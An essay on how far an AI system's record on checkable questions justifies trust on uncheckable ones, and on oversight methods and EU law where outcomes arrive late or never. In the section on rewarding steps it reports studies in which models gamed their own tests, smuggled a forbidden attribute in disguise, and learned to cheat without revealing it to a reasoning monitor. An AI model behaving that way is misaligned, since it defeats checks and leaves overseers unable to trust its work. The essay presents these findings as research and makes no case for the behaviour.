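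*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken conclusion that a system is safe, even if no AI agent is sabotaging the research. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. One such task is deciding how much a measurable proxy reveals about a system's danger. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies such as tests of honesty or methods that examine a model's internal workings.

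An agent can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct results. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of dangerous systems. If they miss systems independently, only one dangerous system in 1,000 will pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they all miss the same systems, 100 in 1,000 will. An agent could therefore report each test's result accurately and still be wrong about the overall risk by a factor of 100. Experiments on deliberately flawed models might reveal some of the overlap, but researchers would again have to rely on argument to judge whether those models resemble the ones people should worry about.

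A safe release would be only weak evidence that the assessment was right, since even a release with a 20% chance of disaster will probably go well. No estimate could show whether a company has a right to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf.

Carlsmith suggests having automated researchers start with research people can check, and using much of it to improve ways of evaluating research they can't check, including methods for overseeing AI and detecting models that deliberately hide their aims. This seems sensible because people could test a new reviewing method on arguments with known flaws, though the method may not detect flaws that nobody has thought of.

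In a discussion of the essay, Carlsmith notes that people have a better record of evaluating work in biology, physics and computer science than in philosophy or futurism. He is more hopeful about alignment research because he thinks much of it resembles those sciences. AI reviewers don't yet seem to be a good replacement for people on the philosophical part. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Such arguments have no answer key, so the models' scores were presumably compared with human judgments too.

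## Whether success on checkable cases justifies trust on uncheckable ones

A developer who can't check an AI system's moral advice, or its argument that a new model is safe, can still test the system on questions with known answers. If it has been right wherever anyone could check, the developer may conclude that it is probably right elsewhere too. People often reason this way about each other. For example, a patient whose doctor has been right for twenty years will usually trust the doctor's opinion on a question that no test can settle.

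Success on checkable cases sometimes clearly justifies trust on uncheckable ones. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 X-rays, and a flood then destroys the follow-up records of 100 patients. If the system was right on 95% of the other 900, it was probably right on roughly 95 of the 100, because the flood had nothing to do with how hard their X-rays were to read. In bail and coma cases, the missing outcomes aren't a random sample. They mostly belong to people whom a judge considered more dangerous or a doctor considered more hopeless, so a system's accuracy on everyone else may not hold for them.

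Moral advice is further removed from the checkable cases, and the best argument for extending trust to it is that both kinds of question require the same skills. To advise the woman whose father has dementia, a chatbot has to read her account carefully, notice what she left out, and see when a principle would have absurd results in another case. It needs those skills for law and medicine too, where mistakes come to light. A system that caught every hidden assumption in a mathematical proof would probably catch at least some in an argument about inheritance tax.

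That is a good reason to expect some transfer to uncheckable cases. But a system could also have learned to be careful only where carelessness was penalized.

### Two hypotheses with the same record

Suppose a developer is considering two hypotheses about a system. If it is *sound everywhere*, it answers 95% of all questions correctly. If it is *sound only where corrected*, it answers 95% of checkable questions correctly, because people corrected its errors on such questions, but only 60% of the rest. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between them:

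new odds = old odds × P(evidence if sound everywhere) / P(evidence if sound only where corrected)

Under both hypotheses, the chance of a correct answer to any checkable question is 95%. Each success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, and each error multiplies them by 0.05/0.05 = 1, so even a million checks leave the odds unchanged.

The checks do count against a third hypothesis, that the system is mediocre everywhere and answers only 60% of questions correctly. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, a record of 19 correct answers out of 20 reduces the chance of general mediocrity to less than 0.1%. The chance that the system is sound everywhere rises from 33% to 50%, and its expected accuracy on uncheckable questions rises from about 72% to 77%. A good record therefore justifies more trust, but after the first few dozen checks, further successes add almost none.

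The starting odds then matter a great deal. One reason to take the less flattering hypothesis seriously is that training corrects only the errors that a test or a rater can detect. For example, the coma models described earlier were almost equally accurate on patients with known outcomes but disagreed widely about those who died after life support was withdrawn. More tests on known outcomes would be unlikely to show which model was right.

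Better evidence comes from questions that everyone thought uncheckable when the system answered them, but that someone later checked. Suppose an AI system assesses asylum claims from a dictatorship, then the government falls and its police files become public, making it possible to check ten of the assessments. Suppose also that a system that is sound everywhere would get 95% of such cases right, while one that is sound only where it was corrected would get 60%. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the system is sound everywhere by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and each error divides them by eight (0.40/0.05). Starting from even odds, ten correct answers raise the odds to 99 to 1. With eight correct answers and two errors, the system is slightly more likely to be sound only where it was corrected than to be sound everywhere.

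DNA testing provided this kind of evidence about juries. It became available in the late 1980s and exposed wrongful convictions from years when nobody expected such a check. But it could settle only cases in which the culprit had left biological traces and somebody had kept them. The asylum claims that police files settle might also be unusual, since a well-documented arrest may have been easier to assess originally. The evidence is also much weaker if the system could predict which of its answers someone would eventually check.

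### How a novice can recognise an expert

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman asks how a layperson who can't judge a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The layperson can consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials and appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but if only experts know the answers, a layperson seems unable to tell whose past answers were right.

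Goldman's solution is that some claims novices can't check at first become easy to check later. In 2000, almost nobody could have said whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that she has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is. A novice can also infer that a mechanic who repairs an air-conditioning system has expertise, because she could have tried so many things that luck is an unlikely explanation. Novices can then extend their trust to people whom these proven experts have trained and vouched for.

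It is harder to say how far trust earned on checkable cases can extend. An astronomer's record on eclipses is a reason to believe her about the next one, but hardly a reason to believe her about whether the government should pay for a new telescope. A chatbot answers both kinds of question, predicting the cost of a year's care and judging what a daughter owes her father. Someone has to decide whether these require the same expertise, because the chatbot's record on costs can't settle that.

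The other kinds of evidence are weaker, particularly for AI. An expert who rebuts every objection while her opponent rebuts none may well know more. But Goldman warns that polished debaters can look better informed than they are, and language models are very polished. Bias can be easier to spot. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies that evaluate their own models have a similar interest in the result.

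Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and the endorsement of a second, independent and equally reliable expert raises the multiplier to sixteen. But if the second expert follows the first, and is 80% likely to endorse what she endorses whether the claim is true or false, his agreement adds nothing and the multiplier stays at four. AI models that learned from much the same text may be closer to copying each other than to being independent.

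### The missing check on moral expertise

The philosopher Sarah McGrath doubts that anyone can identify moral experts in the way Goldman describes, and explains why in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. Anyone can test a weather app by looking outside, and people who know nothing about making shoes can find out which cobbler's shoes last. But to decide whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is the more reliable guide to ethics, people have to use their own moral judgment. Pierson pointed out that the people best able to recognise a moral expert are therefore those who need one least, because people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share it. People with no sense of direction, by contrast, can still find a good navigator.

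McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may be better than others at finding them. These people are hard to identify because there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", as Sherman (2014) quotes her in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. Singer has proposed criteria such as logical skill, knowledge of moral theories and time to think. McGrath replies that attentive undergraduates would meet them, and that professors who meet them to a far higher degree still contradict one another.

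She regards this as a difference of degree, since unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence of injustice. She also suggests that if two friends often disagree, and one repeatedly comes to agree with the other after reflection, that friend has a reason to trust the other on the questions they still dispute. That seems reasonable between friends, but it is less reassuring with a chatbot, because one that was merely persuasive would build up the same record of agreement.

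Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, distinguishes having moral knowledge from giving others good grounds to trust it. Non-experts can reject an adviser who contradicts herself, can't explain why she treats similar cases differently, or can't answer simple objections. But Cholbi accepts that followers of rival theories may pass these tests equally well. An adviser who relies on principles gives people something to examine, unlike one who simply sees what is right in each case. A chatbot can produce a principle to support almost any verdict, though, so producing one is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

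Sherman's reply to McGrath starts from McGrath's concession that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because money from the slave trade probably distorted the opponents' thinking. Nobody had independently checked that money distorts moral judgment in particular. But people knew that it distorts judgment on other subjects, and it would be surprising if the effect disappeared where mistakes are hardest to detect. Sherman tentatively extends the argument to current disputes over same-sex marriage and equality for women.

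Failure on checkable cases is fairly strong evidence for distrusting an AI system on uncheckable ones. If a system flatters users about their business plans, and the facts later expose the flattery, a developer should expect it to flatter them about their moral choices too. Finding no flattery about business plans would be weaker evidence that the system can be trusted on moral choices, because training may have removed the flattery only for business plans.

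Lohmar (2021) argues in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* that moral philosophers are generally more reliable than the average person on moral questions and plausibly count as moral experts. Before an important moral decision, people gather facts, consider similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to others. They expect to judge better after doing this, and moral philosophers do much more of it.

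This is the argument from shared skills again, and it has some force. But if philosophers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so as a group they have done no better than chance on it. They could still do better than other people on moral questions overall, but the evenly split questions are often the ones people most want advice on.

### When human intuition earns trust

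Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who make quick judgments at work. Kahneman and Klein came from opposing traditions, one that studied errors of intuition and one that admired the intuition of experienced professionals, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting often meet the first condition. The future price of a single share and long-range political events hardly do, so confident intuitions about either deserve little weight.

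Feeling confident is a poor guide because it doesn't depend on either condition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise require accurate feedback and a predictable task, and they count someone as an expert only if that person can reproduce their superior performance.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with reliable feedback "kind" and those with missing or misleading feedback "wicked". Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats the example of a meteorologist, who works in a kind environment. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked one is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. Each new case made him more confident. A later paper by Hogarth and colleagues, recommended in the engineer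 Marc Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), distinguishes the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. Learning is a safe guide only when the two settings match.

Unlike a firefighter, an AI model doesn't need prompt feedback, because it can learn from records of decisions that other people made decades ago. But it still needs accurate feedback from cases like those it will face. A model trained on a million records from the typhoid doctor's ward would have learned to make the same mistake he did.

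Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An auditor uses the same general intelligence for both, so this is evidence against assuming, at least in people, that someone with good judgment on one task will have equally good judgment on others.

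### The tournament's resolved questions

One large study has looked for a link between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their views about the distant future. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

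Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The short-run results are therefore little help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists.

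These results don't prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term risks. Nobody knows the true risks for 2100, so the researchers could only compare people's accuracy on checkable questions with their opinions about those risks. If less skilled forecasters guessed too high as often as too low, skilled ones could be much closer to the truth without being more worried on average. The test was also fairly insensitive. With at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 wouldn't be statistically significant, and 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Someone who habitually expects nothing unusual would have done well on those, but that habit doesn't help much in judging the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

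The results also differed by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The experts had also put the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Events have supported the experts' higher figure a little, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but predicting exam scores is a different task from predicting whether a powerful system would kill everyone.

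The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. More questions will resolve in 2030 and allow a test of forecasts over about eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that human-level AI exists, so even that outcome depends on his judgment.

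### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Researchers can test transfer in AI directly by training a model only on easy problems and then giving it hard ones. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues did this with open language models and questions that ranged from primary-school science to university level. They measured how much of the improvement from training on hard questions could be achieved by training on easy ones. Suppose a model scores 50% on hard questions without extra training, 70% after training on hard questions, and 66% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions then achieves 16 of the 20 percentage points of improvement, or 80%. In the actual experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%.

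That supports the hypothesis that skill extends beyond the cases people corrected. Later in 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found something similar for judging answers. Evaluators they trained on easier maths problems helped models do better on harder ones.

Other results are less encouraging. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on the flawed answers of weaker ones, to imitate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models often did much better than their supervisors on standard language tasks. But on the task closest to a value judgment, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the method usually closed only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. In 2025, Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands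 of language models had done on them. Training on easy questions often helped little on much harder ones, and the gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. This ranking measured difficulty for models, whereas most of Hase's measures reflected difficulty for people, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The researchers already had answers to the hard problems, as in the debate experiments. The results therefore give more reason to trust a model on a difficult chemistry question that nobody has had time to check than on a question of another kind.

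Before the experiments began, the models had also been trained on a large amount of text, including university-level science. Training on school questions may mainly have taught them to use what they had already learned, much of it from authors who had checked their facts. Text about what a daughter owes her father contains many opinions but no checked answers, so training on easy cases may have no comparable knowledge to bring out.

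## How oversight should differ when verification is late, partial or absent

An AI system's good record on checkable questions is limited evidence about its uncheckable decisions, so people need other ways to oversee those. Outcome oversight judges a decision-maker by how its decisions turn out, and process oversight judges it by how it reaches them. When outcomes are known quickly, as with election forecasts, outcome oversight takes little effort and is hard to game. Otherwise, an overseer has to rely more on process, and the best methods depend on whether the outcome is late, visible only for some cases, or missing.

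### When the outcome is late

An overseer can at least make sure that a late outcome will be informative, for example by using sealed predictions. Before anyone acts, the AI system records a probability, the event it refers to and the date on which someone will check, and a third party keeps the record. The developer can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the record that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the record. The record should include random text so that outsiders can't guess its contents by trying every percentage. Hiding the prediction from the people making the decision prevents them from making it come true by acting on it. The developer also can't quietly drop bad predictions if it has to register every one.

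A prediction can't help anyone while it is sealed, so an overseer should reveal any warning that could save a life, even if that makes the test less informative.

Late outcomes are also useless if nobody can reconstruct the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates whether a decision can be reconstructed from whether it was right. In one example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and goes through. If it later proves fraudulent, an investigator needs the score, the threshold, and the model's version and inputs to tell a bad prediction from a badly chosen threshold. Solozobov concludes that systems that follow fixed rules produce five of the six kinds of record needed almost automatically, while AI agents that divide a task among themselves produce none of them in full. This assessment is theoretical,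 but it suggests that record-keeping will get harder as agents take over more decisions.

Approvals can also expire. Suppose an insurer's system handles 5,000 claims a year and each takes three years to resolve. It will have handled 15,000 claims before the insurer learns how the first one ended. A regulator could approve the system for 2,000 claims and extend the approval only when their outcomes are known. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. Under *Article 44*, certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the assessors can extend them only after a re-assessment. But expiry achieves little if nobody has collected outcomes by then, because the assessors will have no more evidence than they had the first time.

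### Early indicators of a distant outcome

Some outcomes take so long that overseers need a substitute. A surrogate is an early measurement, such as the size of a tumour, that researchers use to estimate an effect on a later outcome, such as survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. They first use older data, containing both early and late outcomes, to learn how strongly each early measurement predicts the late outcome. Then they measure how a new policy changes the early ones. In the simplest version,

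estimated long-run effect = b₁ × (effect on indicator 1) + b₂ × (effect on indicator 2) + …

where each b is a weight learned from the older data. Suppose an AI system that assigns people to training courses raises employment by 5 percentage points after three months and by 12 points after 18 months. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.5, the estimated effect on long-run employment is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 points.

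The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the policy affects the long-run outcome only through the early indicators. Two people with the same background and the same early employment record must have the same prospects, whether or not the system chose their course. The method also assumes that the early indicators relate to the long-run outcome in the same way in the older data and the new setting.

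Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 points over nine years. In place of the older data, they used data from three other places in the same trial, covering the same nine years. With those and only the first 18 months of data from Riverside, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7.

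Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Someone with only the first 18 months of results couldn't have tested that assumption. Athey and colleagues had the later results, so they could test both this assumption and a second one. The second failed, though the estimate still came out well.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* compared estimates based on early indicators with the actual results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The estimates understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the indicators missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. The researchers suggest treating such an estimate as a reasonable lower bound. Doing so would be risky when an AI system may be causing harm, because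 missing indicators could also make the harm look smaller than it is.

A system trained to improve early outcomes can also weaken their link to later ones. If developers reward a placement algorithm for getting refugees into work within 90 days, it may favour places with plenty of short-lived jobs. Data on refugees placed before the algorithm was introduced wouldn't reveal the problem.

### When only some outcomes appear

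A bank can test its refusals by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Suppose it earns $200 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $1,000 on each default, so lending is profitable when the chance of default is below about 17%. Its AI system estimates one group's risk at 20%, and the bank refuses them all. It then approves 200 of them at random, and 20 default. The estimated risk is now 10%, give or take about four points, so the system's estimate was too high, and the bank has made $16,000 on the test. If 40 had defaulted, as the system predicted, the bank would have lost $8,000 and learned that the refusals were justified. The selection has to be random because loan officers would choose the most promising applicants.

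The bank bears most of the cost of this experiment, though people who default suffer too. If a court randomly released some defendants whom a judge thought violent, the harm would fall on victims who had never agreed to the experiment. Jailing people at random would be worse, because the court would be deliberately harming them to learn something. It would be more defensible for a court to have two judges read each file and to draw lots only when they disagree about release. The court would learn more about borderline defendants, but nothing about those whom both judges would jail.

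Randomising only whether the judge sees a risk score, as in the Dane County trial, is milder still. But Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of such a trial can change how judges respond. A judge who sees the score in half of her cases may ignore it to treat all her cases alike, even if she would have used it had she seen it every time. She may also stop responding to the score if the tool labels too many people high-risk, or if she sees it make mistakes. A court could test for the first effect by showing different judges the score in different shares of their cases. The argument is based on mathematical models and simulations, so it is unclear how large these effects are among real judges.

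Making some decisions at random doesn't help where neither option produces an outcome that is easy to observe. An asylum office that accepted some doubtful claims at random still wouldn't learn whether those people would have been in danger at home. It would have to follow up the people it refused, and many would be hard to find. If it traced 40 of 100 refused applicants and found that two had been persecuted, the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 62, because the fate of the other 60 would be unknown.

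Follow-up can also endanger the person being traced. Questions about a dissident who was refused asylum and sent home may attract the attention of the police she fled, so an independent organisation should do the tracing, and only if she consented before leaving. A lender has a much easier task, since credit records may show whether people it refused repaid loans from other lenders. Those loans may have had different terms, but the records are cheap to check and doing so puts nobody at risk.

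### Measuring noise when no answer is available

When nobody will ever know the right answer, an overseer can still measure how much decision-makers disagree. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes the best-known noise audit. Managers at an insurance company wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, the people who set premiums, priced each one independently. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of their two quotes, which is the gap between $9,500 and $16,700, for example. Quotes that are too high don't make up for quotes that are too low, because the company loses customers when it overprices and loses money when it underprices.

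The audit didn't need to establish the correct premium, which is its great advantage and also its main limitation. The average squared error of a set of judgments has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the average judgment is from the truth, and noise is how widely the judgments vary around their average. A noise audit measures only the noise. If the correct premium for the case above was $13,000, the two underwriters' mean squared error is about 13.0 million. Software that always quotes $9,500 has no noise, but its squared error is only slightly lower, at about 12.3 million. Software that always quotes $8,000 would also pass every noise audit, but its squared error is 25 million, nearly twice that of the underwriters.

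Reducing noise improves accuracy if the bias stays the same, but a company that replaces 50 underwriters with one AI model changes the bias too, perhaps for the worse. Running the model repeatedly would show only whether its decisions are consistent. A more useful audit would compare its decisions with those of people and other developers' models, then investigate the cases where they differ most.

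### Reasons, appeals and who sets the weights

A person affected by a decision often knows things that the overseer doesn't, so it helps to give her reasons that she can dispute. An asylum seeker who is told she was refused because she waited three weeks before fleeing might explain that her child was in hospital. She wouldn't know to mention this if she were told only that her score was 0.31. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But the reason an AI system gives may have had nothing to do with its decision. An overseer can partly test for this by changing the stated fact and running the case again. If the overseer removes the three-week delay from the file and the system still refuses her, the delay wasn't decisive.

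Objections achieve little unless someone has the authority to act on them. In 2020, after the UK cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than predicted. Nobody could say which grades were correct, because the students hadn't sat the exams. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The government abandoned the adjusted grades within days, but only after public protest.

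An appeal body should be able to hear new evidence and reverse the decision. It should also review a random sample of favourable decisions, since people who got what they wanted won't appeal. Where a decision depends on contested values, a panel should include people who disagree about those values and publish how it split. A platform could go further and act only on what opposing sides both accept, as bridging does, but a hospital may have to decide before its panel agrees.

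Overseers commonly prefer decisions that people can reverse. Reversibility is most valuable when more evidence is coming, because people can then act on it. If no more evidence will come, there is less reason to wait, although people may still change their minds about what matters. Delay also causes harm. For example, an asylum seeker who waits three years for a decision can't get those years back.

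Officials whom the public can question and remove from office should choose the decision threshold. For example, an AI system might estimate that a defendant has a 30% risk of committing a crime, while a legislature decides how much risk justifies jail and publishes that threshold before any particular defendant's case comes up. The legislature could still choose badly, but people would know the threshold and could campaign to change it.

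### When a fair procedure is enough

A fair procedure does not always make a result right, even when nobody can check the result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished the situations in which it does.

*Perfect procedural justice* has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to produce it. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, she will cut it equally. In *imperfect procedural justice*, the standard exists but no procedure is sure to meet it. A trial should convict only the guilty, but a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. *Pure procedural justice* has no independent standard, so the result is fair because people followed a fair procedure. In Rawls's example, gamblers' winnings are fair, whatever they are, if the bets were fair and nobody cheated.

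An asylum hearing, like a criminal trial, can be fair and still reach the wrong result. Suppose a tribunal gives a claimant a lawyer, a good interpreter and plenty of time, and then wrongly disbelieves her. The tribunal may not deserve blame, but it has still sent a refugee back to danger. Calling the refusal correct because the hearing was fair would conceal the error. By contrast, if two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, a lottery between them can't pick the wrong patient, because neither choice is better.

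The question of how heavily a county should weigh needless jailing against crime seems to lie between these cases. A fair vote gives even the losing side a reason to accept the result, but jailing everyone of one religion would be unjust even if a fair vote approved it. A moral realist may think there is a correct weight and that voting is an imperfect way to find it.

Rawls also pointed out that pure procedural justice requires people to actually carry out the procedure. Nobody can justify taking someone's money by saying that the person might have lost it in a fair bet. This seriously limits the use of AI to simulate decisions. Software that predicts how twelve jurors would rate a comment gives a platform evidence about their opinions, but the jurors haven't voted. If the platform's only justification is that a fair panel decided, an accurate prediction of the panel's decision isn't enough.

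### Judging people by process or by results

Experiments on people give some idea of when each kind of oversight works better. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and J. Frank Yates compared people who expected to be judged on how they reached their answers with people who expected to be judged on their accuracy. Accountability for the procedure improved calibration, while accountability for outcomes mainly made judgments noisier. One plausible explanation is that people can be under pressure to be accurate without knowing how to improve.

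Bart de Langhe and colleagues found in 2011 that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In three experiments, it improved judgments when each piece of information contributed separately to the answer, but not when the pieces interacted, for example when a symptom was alarming only in combination with another. Having to justify a judgment seems to encourage step-by-step analysis, which doesn't suit every problem.

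In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a much longer experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters accountable only for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable only for reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which made its readers more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the reasoning-only group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy-only group.

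The tournament's questions resolved regularly, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory results. An overseer should therefore rely heavily on outcomes that arrive often, and also ask for reasons so others can learn from them. There is less evidence about decisions whose outcomes never arrive, because all three groups of researchers needed correct answers to make the comparison.

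### Rewarding an AI system's steps

AI developers face the same choice when they train a model to reason. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewards for correct final answers with rewards for correct steps on school maths problems. Both methods produced about as many correct answers, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it. The best previous system had made reasoning errors in 14% of its correct solutions, and the DeepMind team reduced that to 3.4%. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used models to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems. A model trained on people's ratings of each step picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers.

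Developers nevertheless came to rely mainly on checking final answers for maths and code. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its R1 model in 2025, it listed rewards for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts. The company had trouble defining a step and judging whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit whatever judged the steps.

*MONA*, a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes rewarding steps for a different reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a model can learn a high-scoring plan that its overseer never understands. Under MONA, the reward for each step depends on how useful an overseer expects it to be, not on what it later leads to.

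Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If it is rewarded whenever the program passes, it can learn to write easy tests. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends on whether the overseer thinks they are good, so the model gains nothing by making its next task easier. In another experiment, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding whether to approve the loan. With ordinary training, it learned to pass on the nationality in disguised form, and MONA prevented this.

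A model trained this way won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. For example, it might never learn a chess sacrifice from an overseer who sees only the loss of a queen. This is a serious drawback where software can check the result, but a smaller one where nobody could have recognised success anyway.

Process oversight can reward reasoning that merely looks good. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found direct evidence of this. They trained a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the first model for suspicious reasoning, it eventually learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

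Even without training, a judge may reward the wrong features. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had three AI models grade the reasons AI agents gave for investment decisions, before anyone could know the returns. The judges agreed fairly well overall, but on a five-point scale they scored very short, correct explanations 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones. Human experts might not do better, because they wouldn't know the returns either and might also prefer a well-presented explanation.

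Defenders of process oversight can reply that an overseer can check quotations against their sources, repeat calculations and test whether the stated reason affects the decision, rather than approve whatever sounds convincing. Developers can also use a model's private reasoning to detect cheating without training the model to make that reasoning look better. MONA rewards steps rather than explanations, and the model gains nothing from setting up a reward that arrives later.

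These are good answers to hidden plans, but they are less convincing for honest mistakes that the overseer shares. If she believes that daughters owe their parents more than sons do, step-by-step approval will teach the model to reason carefully from that premise.

### What the law requires

Most of the detailed duties that the EU AI Act sets for what it calls high-risk systems don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for systems used in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

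*Article 14* will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The amount of oversight must fit the system's risks, autonomy and "context of use". The article doesn't distinguish decisions that people can check later from those they can never check. A regulator could treat this difference as part of the context, but a company could probably comply without considering it.

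*Article 72* requires developers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, though police forces' sensitive operational data is exempt. It doesn't specifically require them to report which outcomes they can't observe. A bail tool's developer might therefore monitor it conscientiously for years using only data on people whom judges released. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that this guidance replaces a binding template. The Commission could easily use it to ask developers to list missing outcomes and say how they will allow for them.

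Other provisions fit late outcomes poorly. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a court may not learn for a year or two whether a defendant reoffended. Some organisations will keep logs longer, and other laws may require it. The expiring certificates also don't apply to most uses where outcomes arrive late, because Article 43 lets developers assess their own systems for credit, policing, asylum, the courts and every other listed high-risk area except biometrics.

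Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by a decision will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't give them a right to have the decision changed. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, already lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and demand that a person intervene. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

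### What a human in the loop can add

Much of this law depends on a person who can overrule the machine. That person can improve accuracy only if they can tell when the machine is wrong. The EDPS warns that adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes. Reviewers may assume the system has better information than they do, or fear blame for overriding a correct decision.

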